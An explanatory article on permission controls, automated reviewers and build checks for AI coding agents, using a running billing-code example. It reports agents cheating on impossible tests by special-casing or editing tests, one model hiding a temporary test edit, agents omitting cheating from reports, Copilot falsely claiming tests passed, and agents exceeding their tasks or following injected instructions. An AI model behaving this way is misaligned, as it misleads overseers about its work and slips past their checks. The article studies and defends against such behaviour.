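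Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which amount to nearly the same thing. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with `python`.

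People seem more cautious when they write rules before the work starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people from outside the software industry set rules for an assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and 114 of the 140 rules were "ask".

During a simulated day, the assistant attempted seven actions that went beyond its task. Despite their caution, the people with rules blocked 40% of these, compared with 60% in a group that had to approve every action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked.

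### How carefully people decide

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and in August it gave a figure of 97%. It attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic's sandbox, introduced in October 2025, lets commands run inside its boundary without a prompt, and the company says this cut the number of prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

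The approval rate doesn't show how many mistakes people make either. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user approves 93% of the total. The 70 refusals could include all 10 harmful requests or none. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the requests, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Similarly, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which may mean they read plans more closely or that plans are more often wrong.

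To measure mistakes, researchers have to know which requests are harmful, so Anthropic planted one in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana has on her laptop and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own automatic reviewer, which it wanted to make the default.

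*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of coding agents in August and September. Participants were recruited through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific, and 203 of 583 submissions remained after duplicates, failed attention checks and suspiciously fast answers were removed. In the final sample, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

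Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that could be due to chance). People who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% versus 43%).

The survey's respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allowlists, which some developers use to approve routine actions in advance. They point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be reasonable, so the 64% describes a habit that isn't always a mistake.

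A survey by Salerno and colleagues found a similar mixture of habit and selective attention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 34% had become less careful over time, but 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests. Some users watch the agent work instead of checking each prompt. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting helps only if the user notices the problem in time, and a deletion can finish in seconds.

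### Review by a second model

Claude Code's automatic mode, or auto mode, gives most of these decisions to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that match the user's narrower standing rules. It sets aside very broad rules, like Ana's rule for Python, while auto mode is on.
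2. It also allows the agent's file tools to edit anything in the project folder, since the user can review those edits later in Git.
3. Other actions, including shell commands and edits outside the project, go to the reviewing model. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at more length only about actions it has flagged.
4. If the model refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

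Because of the second step, the billing agent's file tools could edit `services/auth` without any review if Ana started Claude Code at the top of the repository. Auto mode therefore doesn't replace a write scope within the project.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's auto-review leaves the agent's sandbox limits unchanged, and a reviewing model decides only whether to approve the agent's requests to go beyond them. Trębacz and colleagues say that this model considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects.

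The published error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic's employees, March 2026 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Auto mode | Deliberately vague requests, April 2026 | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from the tester study, August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
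| Auto mode | Artificial attacks in real coding sessions, August 2026 | 7%, down from 12% before improvements | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Office, banking and travel tasks, September 2026 | 30%, weighted by possible harm | 1.3 to 2.5% |
| Codex auto-review | Artificial cases of overeager behavior, April 2026 | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's own work |

The last entry is a maximum because auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in that sample, and some of the refusals may have been correct.

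At the March rates, auto mode would miss about two of the ten harmful requests in the earlier example and needlessly refuse about four of the 990 harmless ones. People who performed like the paid testers would miss about nine of the ten harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different kinds of requests.

In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't approved overwriting the project's history.

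Vague requests make that judgement harder. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 vague requests for routine jobs, such as clearing old branches and restarting services. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewing model. The model also allowed 70.3% of the actions it reviewed and should have blocked. Anthropic has since improved the reviewer but hasn't published a result on the same requests.

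The September figures come from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode on tool calls that a task did not need. Calls that could do more harm counted for more, so the 30% isn't a simple share of calls. It measures how much unnecessary access the reviewer leaves open, including access that agents might never try to use.

Evidence from everyday use favors auto mode but is hard to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, another model graded the harm, and people may choose different modes for different work.

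### Fixed limits and exceptions

Fixed limits avoid these errors because they don't require judgement, so the thousandth request gets the same answer as the first. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect model reviewers to offer that guarantee. Anthropic argues that an administrator should set an absolute limit when a typical user lacks the expertise to judge a request. It therefore designed Cowork, its agent for general office work, around a virtual machine instead of asking office workers to assess shell commands.

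But a fixed list also blocks legitimate requests that nobody foresaw. Ana's limit blocks a correction to `shared/money.py` as well as the deletion of `services/auth`. If nobody can grant an exception, she has to leave the fault in place, fix it herself or widen the list. Trębacz and colleagues also report that frustrated users switch to full access, which removes the limits.

A crude list can also allow more than a model would. Sharma and colleagues tested a fixed list that named the tools each task needed but didn't restrict what the agent used them on. By the same weighted measure, it allowed 36% of the unneeded calls, compared with 30% for auto mode. A list written from the known solution to each task, down to the exact file or payment, allowed 0.2%. Nobody has that solution before real work begins, but the result shows how much the effectiveness of a fixed limit depends on the precision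 of its list.

Products use fixed limits for routine actions and leave exceptions to a person or model. In OpenAI's own setup, Codex has to run in a sandbox where it can write only to listed folders. Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox, and unfamiliar internet domains need approval. Anthropic designed Claude Code's reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command manually. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

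Referring difficult cases to a person doesn't guarantee a better decision. In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each action first and referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

### The request to edit the shared library

To correct `shared/money.py`, the billing agent might ask Ana to approve the command `python fix_rounding.py`. She can't tell from the command which file it will change. By approving it, she might also allow more than she intends, because a command that runs outside the sandbox can change other files too.

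The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to approve access with clear bounds (81%) and less willing when a request didn't fit the task (67%). In the interviews, people also considered whether they could undo the action. Wu and colleagues recommend showing which files an action will touch and what it will change. A request that follows this advice could look like this, if a refund script also uses the faulty function:

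```
Task:         Correct the tax total on invoices
Reason:       line_tax() rounds each line before the total is added up
File:         shared/money.py (outside the write scope)
Change:       4 lines [view]
Also used by: tools/refunds.py
Undo:         Git can restore the file; it has no unsaved changes
Access:       This file, for this edit only
If refused:   Stop and report the fault; do not copy the function
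```

The harness should fill in the parts of this that it can check itself, including the file, the changed lines and the state of Git. The model has to supply the reason, and it may have misunderstood the fault, so Ana should compare the reason with the changed lines. The access line should describe a limit that the sandbox will enforce.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the changed lines in code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. No one has yet tested whether a preview in the request itself would improve decisions. The line about the refund script may matter most to Ana because it shows that correcting invoices will also change refunds. She has to build the project and run its tests to find out whether refunds are still correct.

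## What does a successful build show about a proposed change?

A successful build shows that the build tools could still turn the changed source code into a program. It doesn't show that the program works correctly, for example that it charges the right tax. Tests can show that the tax is right for the amounts tested, and a reviewer may notice a fault that no test covers.

### Formatting, compiling, tests and review

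Suppose Ana approves the edit to `shared/money.py`. `line_tax()` now returns the exact tax on each line, and `invoice.py` has to add up the lines and convert the total to whole cents. The project has one test of this, in which three lines with 33.4 cents of tax each must come to 100 cents. The agent could write the conversion in any of these ways, but only `round(total)` is right:

| Conversion | Three lines of 33.4 cents (100.2 in total) | Three lines of 33.6 cents (100.8 in total) | Compiles? | Passes the test? |
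|---|---|---|---|---|
| `math.ceil(total)`, which rounds up | 101 | 101 | Yes | No |
| `int(total)`, which drops the fraction | 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| `round(total)`, which rounds to the nearest cent | 100 | 101 | Yes | Yes |

A formatting check compares the code's layout with the team's rules, and a linter searches for patterns the team wants to avoid, such as unused variables. Neither would flag any of these three versions.

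All three also compile. For a Python file, compiling shows little more than valid syntax. A missing bracket would make it fail, but a misspelled function name would not. Compilers for languages such as Java also check that names exist and that values have the right type, but they can't check for the required rounding of tax to the nearest cent.

The test rejects rounding up but accepts dropping the fraction, because dropping it from 100.2 gives 100, which is the right answer. A customer with three lines of 33.6 cents would then pay a cent too little. A second test with those amounts would expose the fault if somebody thought to write it.

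Even the correct version can break other code. The refund script also calls `line_tax()`, and for one returned item it now gets 33.4 cents instead of 33. If the payment service accepts only whole cents, the refund fails. If no test runs the refund script, every check still passes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar real case in Django, a framework for building websites. A change to the function `escape()` also required a change to `urlize()`, which processes web addresses. The tests checked only the output of `escape()`, so a fix that left `urlize()` wrong passed.

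A reviewer can check things that the project's tests don't cover. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff judged by hand whether agents' changes were ready to merge, looking at the tests, documentation and formatting as well as the results. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues also consider whether a change alters only what it needs to. But approval shows only that the reviewer found the change acceptable, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the refund script may approve the edit too.

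When an agent writes the tests, they need checking too. Lu and colleagues run an agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Ana's test meets this standard, since the old code gives 99 cents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests did not meet the standard, because they also passed on the code without the fix. Of the 30 merged changes it measured, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

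### How much confidence a pass adds

How much a pass means depends on how often wrong changes also pass. Suppose that 60% of an agent's changes are right, that 95% of the right ones pass the build and tests, and that 40% of the wrong ones pass too. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 changes:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

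The probability that a passing change is right is

P(right | pass) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.73 ≈ 78%.

A pass therefore raises Ana's confidence from 60% to 78%, and a failure lowers it to 11% (30 of 270). With these numbers, a failure changes her confidence more than a pass does.

Better tests make a pass more informative. If only 10% of wrong changes passed, a pass would raise her confidence to 93%. A successful build without tests is much less informative. If every right change and 95% of wrong ones compiled, a successful build would raise her confidence only to 61%.

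An agent that sees the result can also try again. Suppose it replaced each failed change with a fresh attempt that had the same chances, until all 1,000 passed. The number of correct changes would rise from 570 to about 781, but the number of faulty changes that passed every check would also rise, from 160 to about 219.

Tests sometimes reject changes that work and pass changes that are incomplete. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks that uses tests to grade agents, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests demand details that the task never mentions, and others cover too little of the requested feature. Engineers who reviewed the tasks chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the collection. A benchmark's tests are hidden from the agent and have to suit any valid solution, so the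 rates for a project's own tests may differ.

### Checks before a pull request and before a merge

A team can run the same build and tests both before a pull request is opened and before it is merged. If the agent's harness runs them before opening the pull request, the agent gets the errors while it can still correct them, and nobody has to read a change that doesn't build. But this only covers agents whose harness runs the checks. If the CI service runs them before merging, they apply to every pull request, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

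Having a CI service doesn't by itself make a pass compulsory. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, a failed check blocks a merge only if an administrator has made that check a requirement for the branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* sets out how these required status checks work:

- A status of "successful", "skipped" or "neutral" satisfies the requirement. A required check can therefore let a change through without having run its tests.
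- Anyone with write permission to the repository can set a check's status, and so can any connected program with that permission. An administrator can instead accept the status only from one chosen app.
- By default, the rules don't apply to administrators. A separate setting extends the rules to them.

GitHub also lets a team decide which version of the project the check must cover. Suppose the billing agent renames `line_tax()` while a colleague's pull request adds a new call to it under the old name. Each change passes on its own, but together they break the program. Under the "strict" setting, the default for required checks, the second pull request must include the latest version of the main branch before it can merge, and the checks run on the combined code. The "loose" setting doesn't require that update, so it requires fewer builds, but the breakage may appear only after the merge.

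In a busy project, the strict setting forces people to keep updating their pull requests. GitHub's merge queue does this for them by testing each change together with the latest version of the main branch and the changes ahead of it in the queue.

### Spotify's checks before a pull request

Spotify's coding agent works without direct supervision across thousands of software components, mostly on maintenance such as moving code to a newer version of a library. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*, teams merged more than 1,500 of its pull requests in the early stages. In December 2025, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* described how the company checks the agent's work. Spotify distinguishes three kinds of failure:

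- The agent produces no pull request. This is a minor annoyance, and at worst someone makes the change by hand.
- The pull request fails in CI. An engineer then has to decide whether to repair a half-finished change.
- The pull request passes CI but does the wrong thing. Spotify considers this the most serious failure, because such faults are hard to spot in review across thousands of components and can reach users.

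Spotify attributes the two more serious kinds to components with few tests, to agents that go beyond the request, and to agents that can't work out how to run the build. Its system deals with them as follows:

1. The agent edits the code and calls a single verification tool. It doesn't know which checks the tool will run.
2. The tool chooses the checks from the project's contents. If it finds `pom.xml`, the settings file of the build tool Maven, in the project's top folder, it runs the Maven checks. Depending on the component, the tool may format, build and test the code.
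3. If a check fails, the tool usually extracts the most relevant error messages and returns only those. If the checks pass, it returns a very short message. Full build output can run to many pages, which would fill up the limited amount of text the model can take in.
4. Once the other checks have finished, a second model, the judge, compares the changed lines with the original request.
5. The system runs all the relevant checks again before it opens a pull request, whether or not the agent has already called them. If any fails, it opens no pull request and shows the user an error message.

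The last step stops many changes that would have failed in CI from becoming pull requests, and a missing pull request is the mildest kind of failure. It helps less with changes that pass but are wrong, which is partly why Spotify added the judge. Some agents had rewritten code nobody asked them to touch or disabled tests that failed intermittently.

Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent recovered in half of those cases, so roughly one session in eight ended without approval. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many vetoes were right or how many bad changes it approved. The judge also receives only the request and the changed lines. In Ana's case, it would probably approve the new `line_tax()`, because the changed lines don't include the refund script.

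The original checks ran only on Linux machines with one type of processor, so they couldn't build Spotify's iPhone app. By June 2026, the agent could run builds on several operating systems through the company's CI service, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. Developers were also opening pull requests 76% more often, and they wrote most of them with an agent. Spotify now automatically merges changes it considers safe and concentrates human review on the rest. The checks on automatically merged changes therefore have to catch the problems a reviewer would have caught.

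### Failed checks and merge decisions

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how agents' pull requests fare in CI, analyzed 33,596 pull requests from the 2025 versions of Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Projects had merged 71.48% of them. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. Odds are the chance of merging divided by the chance of not merging, so a 71.48% chance is odds of about 2.5 to 1. Lowering those odds by 15% gives about 2.1 to 1, or a 68% chance.

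That is a small drop for a failed check, and the failure may not have caused it. Ehsani and colleagues accounted for the size of each change, but a difficult task could lead to both failed checks and a solution the project doesn't want. Projects also differ in how many checks they run and whether a failure blocks the merge.

They also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 99 rejections to CI or test failures. More often, the reason had little to do with the code: 228 pull requests had closed without any meaningful human response, and 142 duplicated other work. Only 34 were rejected mainly because the solution was incorrect or incomplete. In one of these, a reviewer called the changes to a billing test "entirely wrong".

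Two smaller studies looked only at rejected bug fixes. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, attributed 18.1% of 326 rejections to failed tests, 15.3% to incorrect or incomplete fixes and only 2.1% to failed builds. This fits the idea that these agents can easily produce code that compiles. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, attributed 6.9% of 306 rejections to CI failures and found no clear reason for about half.

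Much of the difference probably comes from Codex. It accounts for 50 of the 59 test failures in Alam and colleagues' sample, and Abujadallah and colleagues left it out. Without Codex, failed tests and builds explain about 5% of the rejections that Alam and colleagues studied. All three studies draw on the same collection of pull requests, so they are not independent evidence.

Projects also merge changes whose checks have failed. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined 6,819 agent pull requests that projects had accepted by August 2025. They compared core developers, who do most of a project's work, with peripheral ones, who contribute less:

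| | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Checks succeeded | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Checks failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| No checks ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |

In one case, a developer asked Copilot to convert a set of interface tests. Copilot reported that all tests were passing, but the CI service showed a failure. After several more attempts, the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing. An agent's report that tests pass therefore can't replace the CI service's record. Accepting a change despite a failed check isn't always careless, though, since a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the change.

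A merge also doesn't show that the agent got the change right by itself. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit reviewer involvement.

### Changes that pass but that maintainers would reject

Someone has to review passing changes to find out how many are acceptable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems, with tests, from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

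The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

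The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could respond to comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades changes with tests the agent hasn't seen and criteria written by the projects' maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the change failed one of the maintainer's essential criteria. If someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

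Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A change scores zero if it fails any essential criterion and can earn partial credit otherwise, so these figures aren't the share of changes a maintainer would merge. The tasks are also deliberately hard. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a fault in one place also fixes the same fault in similar code nearby. An agent that corrected the rounding on invoices but left the same mistake in quotations would fail such a criterion, even though the invoice tests would pass.

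Better tests can catch some of the wrong changes that pass existing tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 7.8% and 12.75% of the changes examined were wrong despite passing their tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing changes, or about 20%. In a sample of 100 rejected changes, 47 had faulty logic, and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

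For 53 of the 500 problems, the stronger tests initially checked for details of the reference solution that a different but valid change might not share, so the researchers had to revise or remove those tests. If Ana adds tests to catch more wrong changes, she could also start rejecting correct ones.

These benchmarks use selected problems, so they don't show how often faults reach real projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a later fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (margin of error 1.10 to 2.39). The study appeared in September 2026, but the pull requests date from 2025. The study also counts only faults that someone noticed and fixed within a month, so the true rates are probably higher for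 both groups.

When changes were merged, few visible signs distinguished those that later needed a fix from the rest. The clearest was the number of commits. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

### Malicious code that works

A build check has limited security value because it catches code that breaks the program but not malicious code that works. Suppose the billing agent follows an injected instruction and adds a line that sends each customer's address to an outside server whenever the program creates an invoice. The program still compiles and calculates tax correctly, and every test can pass unless one examines what the program sends over the network.

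Code can also be insecure by accident. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition used an agent to audit the projects' own solutions. The agent found a security hole in one, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

A person or tool has to look for such code to find it, and many changes get no outside review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that change both a program and the files that control how it is installed and run. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of them merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. The automatic checks may have been the only independent examination of those changes. If the agent has weakened the tests, a successful build is little evidence even that the change avoids ordinary breakage. Running the build also gives the new code whatever access the build has.

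## How is the build check protected from the code it checks?

An agent told to make the build pass can fix the program, or it can change the files that determine whether the build passes: the tests, the build recipe and the CI files. Ana's profile lets the agent write in `tests/billing`, so it could make the rounding test pass by changing the expected total from 100 cents to 99 instead of fixing the code. The build check is reliable only if the folder limit prevents the agent from changing such files. The check is still necessary because the folder limit doesn't restrict what the agent writes inside the permitted folders.

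Even when these files are protected, the build check is still dangerous because it runs code the agent wrote and packages the agent chose, often on a machine that holds passwords and has permission to change the repository.

### How often agents alter or special-case tests

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent earned a pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in programming tasks to contradict the task's description, so that no honest solution can pass. The "one-off" version makes a single expected answer wrong, while the "conflicting" version includes two tests that require different answers for the same input. Agents were instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so every pass counts as cheating.

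GPT-5, the best performer among the models tested, cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks drawn from the real projects in SWE-bench, but on only 2.9% of one-off puzzles that needed just a single function. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, including special-casing, which means writing code that recognizes a test's input and returns the answer needed to pass. Protecting the test files doesn't prevent special-casing, because the agent does it in the code it is supposed to edit.

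Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access and instructions:

| Change | Cheating | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Near zero | Agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | About as good as with full access |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on conflicting puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks | No significant change on the puzzles |
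| Let the agent stop and call for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%; Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less | Slightly worse |
| Allow several attempts, with error messages | The average rose from 33% to 38% | The average rose from 80% to 83% |

Hidden tests work because an agent can't fit its code to a test it hasn't seen, but hiding them also removes information the agent could have used honestly. Read-only tests keep that information available, so they suit a build check better. The last row is a problem for any system that returns errors to the agent and lets it try again, as Spotify's does, because the same feedback helps with both honest repairs and cheating.

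In November 2026, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the single-function part of the benchmark on newer Claude models:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

All of these passes came from special-casing on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's pass rate was 43%. No model passed a conflicting task. The low rates for Opus and Haiku are encouraging, but the tasks were small puzzles, and the 2025 models cheated far more in full-sized projects.

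None of the cheating runs left an edited test behind, but in three runs Sonnet changed the impossible test, ran the tests and restored the file in its next step. A comparison of the files before and after the session would have missed these edits. Programmers sometimes disable a test briefly for honest reasons, for example to see whether the others pass, but a pass recorded while it is disabled is little evidence that the code works. Ghosh therefore waited until the agent's container had stopped, copied the files and ran the final tests on the copy.

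Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced cheating. Without it, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks. It cheated on eight when told that an AI reviewer would read the session, six when told either that a human would review it or just that it was recorded, and one when told not to special-case tests. Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of the 30 ordinary tasks under every wording. Adding such a sentence has almost no downside, though the effect may be smaller in large projects, as it was for GPT-5.

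Asking the agent what it had done also worked well. In all 55 cheating runs in Ghosh's main analysis, the agent admitted the special case when asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs. A second model that read the reports or the session records identified all 55, while fixed rules identified 27. On SWE-bench tasks, however, Zhong and colleagues' reviewing models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating, so a team shouldn't rely on a reviewing model alone.

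*SpecBench* (2026) uses 30 longer projects, from small file readers to operating-system kernels, to compare an agent's pass rate on tests it can see with its rate on tests it can't. A large gap suggests that the agent fitted its code to the visible tests. In some cases, agents stored the visible tests' answers in a table instead of writing the program. A team can do the same comparison by hiding a few tests from the agent, though the agent then gets less help when one of them fails.

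### Honest reasons to change a test

A blanket ban on changing tests would also stop agents from writing new tests, which projects need. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests written by agents. The existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that the agents had changed in Java projects, but only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so passing them is almost no evidence that those changes work. The agents had changed or added tests in about half of the pull requests that changed code.

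Agents' usual behavior fits a rule that allows them to add tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same team's earlier comparison of 6,582 pull requests made with agents and 3,122 made without them. The two groups included tests about equally often (42.9% and 40.0%). When a change touched both code and tests, the odds of adding tests were 1.79 times as high for agents, while people more often modified or deleted old tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests with tests had become more common over time and that projects merged them about as often as those without.

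Some old tests do have to change. Suppose the shared library has a test that expects `line_tax()` to return 33 cents for a line with 33.4 cents of tax. The corrected function returns 33.4, so the test fails because it still expects the old, wrong value. An honest agent would update the test, but that edit would look just like one made to hide a mistake.

Tampering can also be hard to tell from legitimate changes in less obvious files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts changes to sample data, stored outputs and the markers that make a test tool skip a test as possible tampering. But a project may have a good reason to skip a test, such as when it covers a feature that one operating system lacks. A program can detect that one of these files has changed, but someone who knows what the software is supposed to do has to decide whether the change is right.

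### Agents' changes to CI files

Agents seldom change CI files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) uses the same 33,596 pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues. CI files accounted for 7,817 of 711,923 file changes, about 1.1%. (The study's headline figure of 3.25% covers all files in YAML, the format most CI services use for their instructions.) About 7% of the pull requests (2,383) changed at least one CI file, nearly always for GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service.

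Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI files and 71.80% of the others. Ghaleb also examined 99,930 completed GitHub Actions runs from 31,048 pull requests. Runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed the instructions for GitHub Actions and 74.87% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

The success rates only partly support Ghaleb's conclusion that agents' CI changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. They suggest that agents rarely break the CI instructions, but a run would also succeed if an agent removed a failing step. Someone would have to read the changes to find out how many weakened the check.

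If only one agent pull request in 14 changes a CI file, a person can review every one that does without slowing down most of the work.

### Ways to protect the tests, build recipe and CI files

A team can require a separate owner to approve any change to the files that define the build check before it is merged. GitHub projects often have a `CODEOWNERS` file, which lists who is responsible for which files. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) announced a stricter option, in which an administrator names the files and the team that must approve changes to them. GitHub gives CI instructions as an example of files to protect this way.

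The approval should come from someone other than the agent or the person directing it. Where a project requires approvals, the person who gave Copilot the task can't approve the result, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. A reviewing model may now be able to approve it, since GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can turn on such approvals and choose which paths they cover. If administrators leave the tests, build recipe and CI files off that list, a person still has to approve changes to those files.

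Another approach is to let the agent add tests but not edit old ones. Ana could protect her existing test by adding one line beside the other `read` rules in her profile:

```toml
"test_invoice.py" = "read"
```

The agent can still create new files in `tests/billing`, but it can't change the old test, even temporarily. A new file can still change the old test's result, because many test tools load settings from any suitable file in the test folder. Ghosh's rules therefore flag new settings files as well as edited tests.

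The CI service can also run the check as it was defined before the change. It takes the old tests and the build recipe from the main branch and everything else from the proposal, so edits to those files don't affect the result. Zhong and colleagues did this in their read-only experiment by restoring any altered tests before scoring.

GitHub offers a similar protection for sets of CI instructions, which it calls workflows. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from December 8, 2025, workflows started by the event `pull_request_target` would always come from the main branch. A pull request can't rewrite these workflows, but they may still call tests and recipes that it has rewritten. They also run with the repository's secrets, the passwords and keys stored for its workflows, so building unreviewed code in them is dangerous.

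| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Honest work it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's approval | Merging a change to these files that no owner has approved | The owner approves a weakened test without noticing | Any change to these files |
| New tests only | Editing or deleting old tests, even briefly | A new file changes how the old tests run | Tasks that change what the program should do |
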